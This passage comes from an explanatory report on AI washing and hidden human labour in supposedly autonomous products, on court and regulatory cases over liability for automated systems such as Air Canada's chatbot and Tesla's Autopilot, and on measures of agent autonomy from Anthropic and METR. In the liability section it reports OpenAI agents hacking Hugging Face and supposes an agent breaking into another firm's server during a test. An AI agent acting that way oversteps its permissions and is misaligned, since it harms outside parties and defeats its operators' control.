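The most serious allegations are about money. According to the Financial Times, Builder.ai cut its 2024 revenue estimate from $220 million to about $55 million and its 2023 figure from $180 million to about $45 million. It had overstated sales roughly fourfold in both years. *Builder.ai Ex-CFO Subpoenaed in US for Auditor Communications* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that American investigators wanted the former finance chief's communications with the firm's auditor. *Builder.ai's UK founder faces fraud claim in India* (Coyle and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that the founder also faces allegations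 in India of receiving laundered funds. Investors may well have been deceived about the company's sales even though its AI was real.

### AI washing without hidden workers

AI washing, meaning false or exaggerated claims about a product's use of AI, can happen without people pretending to be machines. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, sued Air AI in August 2025. According to the FTC (2025), Air AI advertised "conversational AI" that could replace human customer service staff, and sold it alongside business coaching and licences to resell its services. The FTC alleged that the company misrepresented how well these services performed, promised earnings that buyers were unlikely to see, and failed to honour refund guarantees.

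The FTC announced a settlement in the case on 24 March 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026). The order it proposed to a federal court in Arizona bars Air AI and its operators from selling business opportunities and from making earnings claims they cannot support. The order includes an $18 million judgment but suspends most of it because the defendants cannot pay. They must pay $50,000. The order takes legal effect when a judge signs it.

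The FTC did not need evidence of hidden human workers to bring its case against Air AI. The small businesses that bought the product were harmed if it could not do what a human representative does. The complaint also covers much more than AI, including false promises of earnings and refunds that would have been unlawful whatever the company sold.

American authorities continue to pursue companies over what they tell investors about AI. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the SEC's head of enforcement has said its lawyers are looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. In April 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of two former executives of iLearningEngines, which had marketed itself as an AI-driven education company. But the alleged false statements concerned the company's financial condition, according to Debevoise's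 *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026). The number of AI-washing cases would therefore be a misleading measure of false claims about autonomy.

The Nate and Presto cases also rest on laws that protect investors, rather than drivers who thought software was taking their orders or shoppers whose billing details may have passed through a call centre.

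### Robots and cars with people at a distance

Remote assistance can mean that a person decides each of a robot's movements and the software mostly carries them out, or that the robot works on its own and a person occasionally advises it when it gets stuck. Companies can disclose or hide either arrangement.

In October 2024 Tesla showed its humanoid robot, Optimus, at an event near Los Angeles, where several of the robots danced, served drinks, played rock-paper-scissors and chatted with guests. Palatucci (2025), in *The Autonomy Illusion*, recounts that the Los Angeles Times and other outlets reported within a week that people had been operating the robots remotely, which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had not mentioned while promoting them to the audience. Even a remotely operated humanoid generally needs software to keep its balance, so people probably did not control every movement.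 But the robots looked intelligent because they talked and served drinks, and guests had good reason to feel misled if people were responsible for those abilities.

*Behind the Curtain*, an anthropological essay from Just Tech published by the Social Science Research Council, draws on a year inside a robotics lab and describes two demonstrations of humanoid robots controlled by people. At a conference, a speaker asked a robot for a hug and got one. A hidden operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled its every movement. At a robot race, two engineers stood by with a frame to catch a humanoid if it fell, and two more steered it by keyboard and remote control. People in the hall could see all four engineers, but the camera operator kept them out of the picture, which made the video misleading to anyone who watched it later.

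The robotics company 1X has been more open about NEO, its humanoid robot for the home. When it began taking orders in October 2025, it told customers that its staff could remotely guide the robot through chores it had not learned, in sessions the owner arranges. The staff control the robot directly, but a buyer who knows this has not been deceived about who is doing the work. Disclosure doesn't remove the privacy concern, since a stranger can still see inside the buyer's home while operating the robot.

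Early in 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer told the US Senate that people, including some in the Philippines, help the company's driverless taxis in situations the cars cannot resolve alone. Waymo says these workers advise the cars but do not drive them. If roadworks block a lane, for example, a worker might confirm that the car can go round them, and the car's software would then steer and brake. Palatucci, however, writes that robotaxis are under "frequent remote control", which would make them much more dependent on human workers.

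There is some reason to believe Waymo, because a worker on another continent sees the road after a delay and could not reliably brake for a cyclist who swerves. The car therefore has to handle sudden dangers itself. This is real operational autonomy, though not the complete independence that "driverless" may suggest. Just Tech mentions the testimony alongside a collision a few weeks earlier, in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school. The testimony explains how the company uses remote workers in general and doesn't establish that one was involved in the collision.

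Staff numbers are a useful clue to how much help a fleet gets. If 100 cars each needed help twice an hour, for 30 seconds at a time, they would need 100 minutes of help every hour, which is less than two people's work on average. Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, reportedly had 1.5 remote workers per vehicle, which Palatucci considers hardly better than having a driver. If that means 1.5 people on duty per vehicle at any one time, Palatucci is right. If it counts everyone on the payroll, the comparison is unfair, because a taxi that runs 20 hours a day, seven days a week, would need 3.5 drivers each working 40 hours a week.

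### Ghost work and fauxtomation

Scholars have studied this labour mostly from the workers' side. *Ghost Work* (2019), by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, describes people who do small online tasks that software cannot, such as labelling a picture or checking whether a post breaks the rules. Customers usually don't know these people exist. Amazon runs one of the best-known marketplaces for such tasks, Mechanical Turk. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the idea "artificial artificial intelligence".

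Gray and Suri also argued that automation keeps creating hidden human work. Once software can handle the easy cases, companies try it on harder ones and need people for whatever it still gets wrong. On this view, overall demand for hidden workers can stay steady even as one task comes to need less human help.

The writer and filmmaker Astra Taylor coined "fauxtomation" in 2018 for supposed automation that conceals or relocates human work. Self-service checkouts and Amazon's trolleys, for example, leave the scanning to unpaid customers, although people who scan their own groceries are unlikely to be misled about who does the work. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, told Scientific American that fauxtomation hides people's work and inflates the value of the supposedly automated product.

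Lying about hidden workers and underpaying them are separate harms. An investor in Presto who learns about its workers can revise their valuation of the company, but that doesn't help a poorly paid worker. A company could also pay its remote staff generously and still lie about them.

Just Tech adds that robot builders help hide their own work. Engineers in the lab spent days or weeks on repairs and months on failed attempts to get a robot to open a bottle. The success took up one second of the demonstration video. The engineers told the researcher that they were "just tinkering" and did not think the failures were worth mentioning to outsiders. A video can therefore mislead viewers without anyone having ordered the engineers to do so. Junior staff did much of the unseen work, but the institution got credit for the result.

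However, the essay goes too far in concluding that the autonomy in headlines is "not a real feature" but a performance that hidden workers sustain. That description fits the hug well, but not a robot that opens bottles all day on its own after engineers have spent months repairing it. One lab's prototypes are also weak evidence about commercial software agents that complete long tasks with no one operating them.

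### Human help as a stage

Companies reasonably reply that most automation starts with people doing part of the job. These workers' corrections provide training data, and the workers catch mistakes while the software improves. Raicu notes that some companies seem to regard the hidden workers as an interim step. Dilip Kumar, an Amazon vice president, defended Just Walk Out by pointing out that human reviewers are common in AI systems where accuracy is a high priority.

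If human help is a temporary stage, it should decline. Presto fits this pattern to some extent, since workers entered every order in its first version and about 70% in the next. It later announced a version it described as autonomous, without off-site workers. According to Restaurant Dive, the restaurant's own staff would take over if the software could not complete an order. That would move the remaining human help from a call centre to the restaurant, where customers can see it. But the claim of autonomy came from a press release, and Presto's earlier figures are a good reason to want an independent measurement.

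If the allegations are true, Nate never got past the first stage of relying on contractors. It had bought AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, so Saniger may have expected the software to replace the contractors eventually. But investors were paying partly for the claim that the software already worked, and that expectation would not make the claim true.

In safety-critical products, human help may rightly be permanent. A lift has an emergency button that calls a person. People don't consider the lift a fraud because of it, and most passengers would be alarmed if the button were missing. Palatucci observes that people may also be relieved to learn that a human has to authorise an armed drone's attack. A company that removed its remote staff just to make its cars' autonomy more impressive would be making the cars worse.

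The reply justifies employing the workers but not hiding them. Presto could have sold the same service as "speech recognition with remote order takers". That label would have made Presto sound less like a technology company with great prospects for growth, which is presumably why the description of the service mattered to investors.

### How each claim misled

Sorted by the ways in which a claim of autonomy can mislead, the cases look like this:

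| Product | Problem with the claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nate | People secretly did the work | Criminal charges; founder pleaded not guilty |
| Presto Voice, first version | People secretly entered every order, though software transcribed the speech | SEC findings, which Presto neither admitted nor denied |
| Presto Voice, later version | People secretly completed about 70% of orders until Presto disclosed it | SEC findings and Presto's own filings |
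| Just Walk Out | People checked some purchases out of sight | Amazon accepts that checks took place but disputes how many |
| Builder.ai | No good evidence that people posed as the AI | Former engineers' accounts; separate allegations about revenue |
| Air AI | The company overstated what the product could do | FTC complaint and settlement |
| Optimus, 2024 showing | People secretly controlled the robots | Press reports |
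| NEO | None about remote control, since 1X disclosed it | The company's own description |
| Waymo | "Driverless" may suggest no human help at all | Senate testimony; no public agreement on how often cars need help |

None of these cases was mainly about a company presenting its own decisions as the system's. That tends to happen after something goes wrong, when the parties argue over who is liable. The cases also involved few claims about a machine's inner life, though Palatucci quotes the word "sentient" from the promotion of Optimus.

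### Why scandals can't give a rate

These cases show that some companies have hidden human work, but not how common the practice is. Suppose 1,000 companies sell products as autonomous and five are caught secretly relying on people. That could happen if 50 companies did so and one in ten was caught, or if 500 did and one in a hundred was caught.

Whether hidden human work is exposed depends on luck and on who investigates. An anonymous insider talked about Just Walk Out, and the SEC could obtain Presto's internal messages because the company had sold shares to the public. In 2024, after George Carlin's estate threatened to sue over a comedy special supposedly written by an AI trained on his work, a spokesperson admitted that a person had written it. A company that used hidden workers might never be exposed if it was private and had loyal staff and satisfied customers, or if it replaced the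 workers after a year with software that worked.

Companies are also sometimes wrongly accused of passing off human work as AI. A reader relying on headlines from mid-2025 would have considered Builder.ai a fake AI company for the wrong reason. Such stories are easy to believe because people now expect AI products to rely on hidden human work.

The older cases may also be a poor guide to current products. In 2016 Bloomberg reported that people were reviewing almost all the incoming emails for a scheduling assistant from a start-up called x.ai. Software that could read an ordinary email and arrange a meeting was hard to build then, but a language model can do it cheaply now. The Pragmatic Engineer's argument about Builder.ai therefore applies to many office tasks in 2026, since secretly paying people to do them would often cost more and take longer than using a language model. Companies have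 more reason to hide human work where the software is still unreliable, as with household robots, or where they want to show off a result that agents have not yet achieved alone.

To estimate how common the practice is, researchers would have to choose products at random, including ones nobody suspects, and compare what each company advertises with its staffing records and logs of human intervention. They would also have to check what each company means by "intervention", as Presto's case shows.

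## Court and regulatory cases on who is responsible for an automated system

Nate and Presto described their software as independent while they were raising money or trying to sell it. A company can also cite a system's independence later in its defense, when someone seeks compensation for harm. People then tend to confuse the question of whether the company misled anyone about the system with the question of who should pay for the harm, but a company can lose on one and win on the other.

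### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares after a death in the immediate family. According to the site's chatbot, customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply included a link to the airline's actual policy, which does not allow claims after the trip. Moffatt paid full price both ways and applied for the refund within a week. Three months later an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still refused the refund.

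Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In the best-known passage of *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission".

That was Rivers's description, not the airline's wording. By his account, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot, and did not explain why. The same argument would have excused the airline for mistakes by its human staff, so it didn't depend on the chatbot being autonomous. Saying that the airline pleaded that its chatbot was a legal person is an exaggeration.

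Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the website, and Air Canada is responsible for all the information there, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page. To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt then had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that the information was wrong, that the airline had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the information and lost money as a result.

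Air Canada's stronger argument was that the correct policy was one click away. But Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website more than another, or check one against the other. The airline also relied on contract terms that it never produced. Rivers ordered it to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself so weakly that the result is a poor guide to how a careful defence would do. The reasoning is still a problem for any company whose customers use its software, because Moffatt only had to show carelessness. He did not have to show how the chatbot worked or that Air Canada had deceived anyone. The decision is therefore about who pays, and it contains no finding that Air Canada exaggerated what its chatbot could do.

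### The names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading advertising. The case was not about any particular injury. The DMV objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a sentence on Tesla's website that described trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla's driver-assistance software can steer a car and control its speed, but the driver has to stay attentive.

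The California DMV's *Accusation In re Tesla Inc. dba Tesla Motors Inc* quotes further promises that the car would find its way through city streets and freeways, let its owner out at the entrance and then park itself. These were claims of operational autonomy. The DMV maintained that Tesla's cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles either when the advertisements appeared or when it decided the case.

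Tesla responded to the California DMV's claims by pointing to its many disclosures that drivers must supervise the car, and said that "capability" referred to the future, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023) reports that Tesla also argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by not acting, and that the case violated Tesla's right to free speech. Tesla has long compared Autopilot to an aircraft's autopilot, which does much of the flying but still needs a pilot.

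Tesla's aircraft comparison has some force, since "autopilot" did not mean an empty cockpit before Tesla used the word. But pilots train to supervise an autopilot, and most drivers have only a rough idea of what one does. Tesla argued less convincingly that the sentence about "no action required" described what it intended to achieve. The administrative law judge who heard the case answered that the sentence was in the present tense.

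The judge also considered surveys of people who had seen the marketing, according to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*. Electrek, a news site that is very critical of Tesla, reports in *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* that Tesla's own poll found about a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names. Most buyers apparently understood them, but a third is still a lot of drivers, and their mistakes endanger other people. However, a poll only records what people say about a name, and experiments can test more directly how they drive.

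The judge found "Autopilot" ambiguous enough that a reasonable person could think the car did not need constant attention, though not plainly false. Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the name "Full Self-Driving" literally, but the judge called it "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual".

The California DMV announced on 16 December 2025 that it had adopted these findings (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The DMV permanently set aside the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then avoided any suspension by dropping "Autopilot" from its marketing in California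 (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

The judge declined to order restitution for buyers because the DMV had not established how much the misleading names had cost anyone.

On 13 February 2026 Tesla sued to have the finding reversed, arguing that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused. Complying with the ruling and then challenging it is not really contradictory, as Electrek suggests, because Tesla needed its licence to sell cars in the meantime and a formal finding of false advertising could help people who sue it elsewhere. The lawsuit also raises a fair question about how much confusion a regulator should have to show. But Tesla advertised trips with no action from the driver, so it is in a poor position to complain that somebody might have believed it.

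### The Benavides verdict

Insurance Journal (2026) reports that George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 when he dropped his phone. While he bent down to look for it, the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla.

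They claimed that the car had a defective design and that Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings. Marketing can matter even though neither claim alleges false advertising. In Florida, a jury may consider whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and advertising affects what consumers expect.

Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that the judge's pretrial opinion discussed several of Tesla's public statements. Elon Musk had predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. In a 2016 video, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that "the car is driving itself". The footage later turned out to be staged. According to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million*, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer told the jury in closing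 arguments that even the name "Autopilot" showed that Tesla was willing to mislead people.

Tesla blamed the crash on McGee alone. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that the car was not defective, that the company had provided extensive warnings, and that any missing warning would have made no difference. It also argued that the judge should not have let the jury hear Musk's statements. Its lawyers stressed that McGee had accepted responsibility from the first day.

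This is a serious defence, because anyone who can drive knows not to search the floor for a phone at 62 miles an hour, and another paragraph in the manual would probably not have stopped McGee. The plaintiffs' case is stronger on why a driver would take such a risk. A driver who believes the car is monitoring the road may be more willing to look away, whatever the manual says.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School. Tesla's share of the compensation was more than $42 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million before the trial, Fortune (2025) reports.

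Most of the money is therefore punitive damages, which Tesla challenged. It argued that Florida law allowed no punitive damages in this case, and that if it did, the law capped them at three times the compensation awarded against the company, or about $127 million. Tesla also argued that the Constitution limited them to the same amount as the compensation, or about $42 million.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. The appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that filed a brief supporting Tesla in July. Florida's attorney general has also backed Tesla, and a bill to limit the liability of makers of such systems failed in a Florida Senate committee in March, according to Electrek.

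The jury could hold the driver, McGee, mainly responsible for the crash and still consistently award punitive damages against Tesla. The percentages of fault divide the blame for the crash, while punitive damages depend on how badly the company itself behaved. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that it makes no sense to punish Tesla when the driver was mainly responsible, but a jury could also think that Tesla had knowingly taken risks with other people's lives. Whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough under Florida law is a matter for the appeal.

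### Verdicts and settlements as evidence of deception

The Benavides verdict does not establish that Tesla misled drivers, although Electrek cites it as an answer to Tesla's argument that they were not misled. The jury found Tesla partly to blame for a death, on claims about design and warnings, and could have done so without agreeing about the name "Autopilot". Judge Bloom's ruling means that a reasonable jury could have reached this verdict. The DMV decision is more direct evidence of deceptive marketing, even though no one received money from it, because the judge in that case had to decide whether the words were misleading.

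The evidence from a trial may be more useful than the verdict. The 2016 video would still show what Tesla told the public even if the Eleventh Circuit threw out the whole award.

A settlement proves much less about who is responsible than a court ruling does. In September 2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit over a 2023 crash in California, in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine at about 70 miles an hour. The crash killed the driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, and seriously injured his brother. The settlement spared Tesla a jury trial over Musk's marketing claims (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*).

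This case came closer than Benavides to testing a claim of deception, because the plaintiffs accused Tesla of fraudulent misrepresentation. In May 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed a claim that Tesla had concealed information but let the misrepresentation claim continue. He also called the name "Autopilot" misleading, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). His ruling did not decide whether the misrepresentation claim was true, and the terms of the settlement are confidential.

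A company may settle a case that it expects to win. Suppose Tesla thought it had an 80% chance of winning at trial and a 20% chance of losing $243 million, as it did in Miami. Its expected loss would be

0.20 × $243 million ≈ $49 million

so it would save money on average by settling for anything less, even before legal fees and bad publicity. Tesla had settled at least four other Autopilot cases by February 2026. That suggests it had become more afraid of juries, which is not the same as admitting that it deceived anyone.

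Companies can also win without showing that their advertising was accurate. In August 2025 a federal judge in California allowed some buyers of Tesla's self-driving packages to sue as a group. The judge reasoned that almost anyone spending thousands of dollars on a package would have read Tesla's description first, according to the legal blog post *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025). Tesla objected that there was no proof that every buyer had seen the statement, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. *Tesla Just Won in Court* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the appeals court broke up the group in October 2026. The ruling did not decide whether Tesla told buyers the truth, but few of them will pay for individual lawsuits over the price of software.

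### Who answers for an AI agent

A car's driver is at least in the car, but the person who instructed an AI agent may be asleep when it does something harmful.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, spoke about liability for autonomous agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, a commentary for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls his remarks the Trump administration's clearest statement yet on the subject. Ferguson said that existing consumer protection and product liability law should be tried before Congress writes anything new. He criticised humanlike language about agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability for outcomes they had caused. He argued that when a person tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

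The tool comparison works well for an agent that follows instructions, but it is less helpful for one that does something nobody asked for. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents that the company had not properly isolated from outside systems hacked Hugging Face, an incident that Zweifel-Keegan credits with changing the mood in Washington. OpenAI can be responsible even if no one there ordered the attack, because it chose to run the agents and was supposed to contain them. But that argument depends on the company's carelessness, which the tool comparison leaves out.

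Ferguson's position also doesn't settle which company is responsible when several are involved. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He objected to penalising a developer for deception that other people might commit with its product, and under his leadership the FTC later cancelled the order. His two views are consistent if responsibility falls on whoever uses the tool. A shop that runs an agent built by another firm might then be responsible for the harm it causes, even if the builder's poor design was the cause.

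Ferguson added that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will in practice need permanent logs of who authorised a task, what the agent had permission to do and what limits applied. One remark is weak support for that conclusion, but in a dispute such logs could show whether the customer had allowed a harmful action or the company had enabled it by default.

The FTC has issued a proposed policy statement on how the ban on deceptive practices applies to companies that market AI. It covers what AI systems tell people, not what agents do. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains that the FTC uses companies' marketing as evidence of what they promised. If a company promises its best answer but deliberately designs the system to favour another goal, the FTC would treat that as deception. It would not treat an ordinary error caused by the model's technical limits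 as deception in itself. By the same reasoning, an agent's booking the wrong flight would not prove that its seller deceived anyone, but the seller's promise that nobody needed to check the agent's bookings might.

Other areas of law fit agents less well. In Senate testimony reported by Zweifel-Keegan, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm agreed that agents' actions are not independent of their creators but saw a gap in the laws against hacking. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without permission. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to test the company's own software, and the agent breaks into another firm's server to find an answer. The engineer intended only a test, and nobody can prosecute the agent. The other firm might still be able to sue the engineer's company for negligence, which does not require intent.

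### California's ban on the "AI did it" defence

Since 1 January 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". The rule comes from AB 316, which became law in October 2025. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, mentioned cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm, according to her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

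If the Air Canada case had arisen in California, the ban would have ruled out the argument that Rivers attributed to the airline. The law firm Baker Botts notes that the ban is limited, however, and a defendant may still argue that its AI did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. It may also present evidence that other people were at fault, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill pointed out that the state already made people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. An agent's autonomy alone therefore did not protect a company that had carelessly released a dangerous agent, even before the ban.

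The ban would not affect Tesla's defence in Benavides, because Tesla blamed the driver, who was supposed to be watching, rather than the car. The jury assigned him two-thirds of the blame. Sellers of AI agents could copy this argument, since contracts such as Cognition's and OpenAI's already leave the checking to the customer. Whether the argument is fair or turns the customer into a moral crumple zone would depend partly on whether the company's advertising had suggested that nobody needed to keep watch.

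## Measurements of how much deployed AI agents do without people

Whether a customer can reasonably stop watching an AI agent depends on how much the agent does correctly without help. Developers can study their products' logs to see how long agents run before a person steps in. Outside evaluators can give agents tasks to do without help and count how many they finish. Researchers can spend time with people who use agents to see what work those people still have to do.

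### How long Claude Code runs before it stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has some of the most detailed figures from logs. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code, its own coding agent, and from its public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. It could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but in the API it could see individual tool calls and could not reliably link them into sessions.

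Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent started working until it finished, it asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

An agent that fixes a small bug in 40 seconds has still fixed it alone, so a 45-second median turn does not prove that the autonomy is an illusion. Turns also get shorter when a new model does in ten minutes what its predecessor did in twenty, even though it needs no more help. Anthropic acknowledges this and calls turn length an imperfect proxy. A more serious gap is that turn length does not record whether the user is reading every line or has gone to lunch, so a 45-minute turn shows that nobody interrupted the agent but not that nobody was watching.

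Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used the product around ten times. Anthropic attributes this to users monitoring the run and stepping in when needed, instead of approving each step. On Feng and colleagues' scale they would be moving from approver towards observer, though with much more control than an emergency off-switch would give them. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder jobs, which need more correction.

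Users sometimes interrupt an agent that has not failed. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In 7% of cases they had enough help to continue alone, and in 5% they had changed their minds about what they wanted.

Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On complex tasks it did this more often than users interrupted it, most commonly to offer a choice between approaches. This is a little like a driverless taxi contacting remote staff, except that Claude asks the customer. Asking lowers the product's operational autonomy but may well improve the result.

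Anthropic concludes that its agents could handle more independence than people give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". It points out that the longest turns lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users' growing trust played a part. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is reasonable evidence that less intervention can go with better results. It does not show that the cautious users were wrong, since some may have seen the agent fail on their own projects.

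The public API covers a wider range of products, but software engineering still accounted for nearly half of the 998,481 tool calls sampled. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Human involvement was less common in complex work (67%) than in simple work such as editing a line of code (87%), perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps.

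Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic found that it sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the 73% may be too high. It could also be too low, because a customer's staff can review the output later, where Anthropic cannot see them. Workers like those who typed in Presto's drive-through orders could be missing from such data.

Claude also scored groups of similar tool calls for autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. Routine computer system health checks scored 8.0 and sending meeting reminders scored 7.6, so a company can truthfully advertise an agent as highly autonomous even if it only sends reminders.

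Anthropic sells the product it studied, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs. It also advises governments against requiring human approval for every action, advice that would suit any seller of agents. It emphasizes the 45-minute turns more than the 45-second median, but a company that only wanted to advertise autonomy would probably have left the median out.

The data end in early 2026, and people have since delegated larger jobs. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, several of whom work for OpenAI and two of whom were its paid contractors, analysed the use of OpenAI's Codex in the first half of the year. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. These figures measure what people asked agents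 to do, not whether the agents succeeded. But someone running three agents can hardly read everything each one does, so the agents are getting more operational autonomy whether or not their performance justifies it.

### What a 50% time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests agents without anyone to help them. Its best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs an agent on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The curve has this form:

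p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person takes to do a task, p(t) is the agent's chance of completing it, h is the horizon, and k sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket equals 2, so the chance of success is 50%.

METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

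The horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a person, not how long an agent works unattended. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a "week-long" task might take an agent a day or less.

An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks whose length is near its 50% horizon. GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it completed about a third on every run, failed another third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest. A customer who knew which tasks were in each group could delegate the first group with some confidence and avoid paying for repeated attempts at the second.

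The horizon is some evidence about unattended work, because METR's agents have no person to consult during a run. In each genuine success, an agent does a substantial job without help from anyone like Nate's contractors. But METR's tasks have clear instructions and a score that a computer can calculate, so they are the kind of work where an agent least needs a person.

In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026), one of its main creators gives further reasons for caution. Some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, so a customer can't safely hand over everything shorter than the 50% horizon. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work automated. Even if an agent needs half as many interventions, the remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

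The figures for the longest tasks are also rough. As of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest (METR (2026)). Faisal reports that human times in the new set of tasks are mostly estimates too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty about human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 40-hour horizon anywhere between 17 and 92 hours.

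Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the time people take to do a task is also an uneven measure of its difficulty. For AI systems, moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

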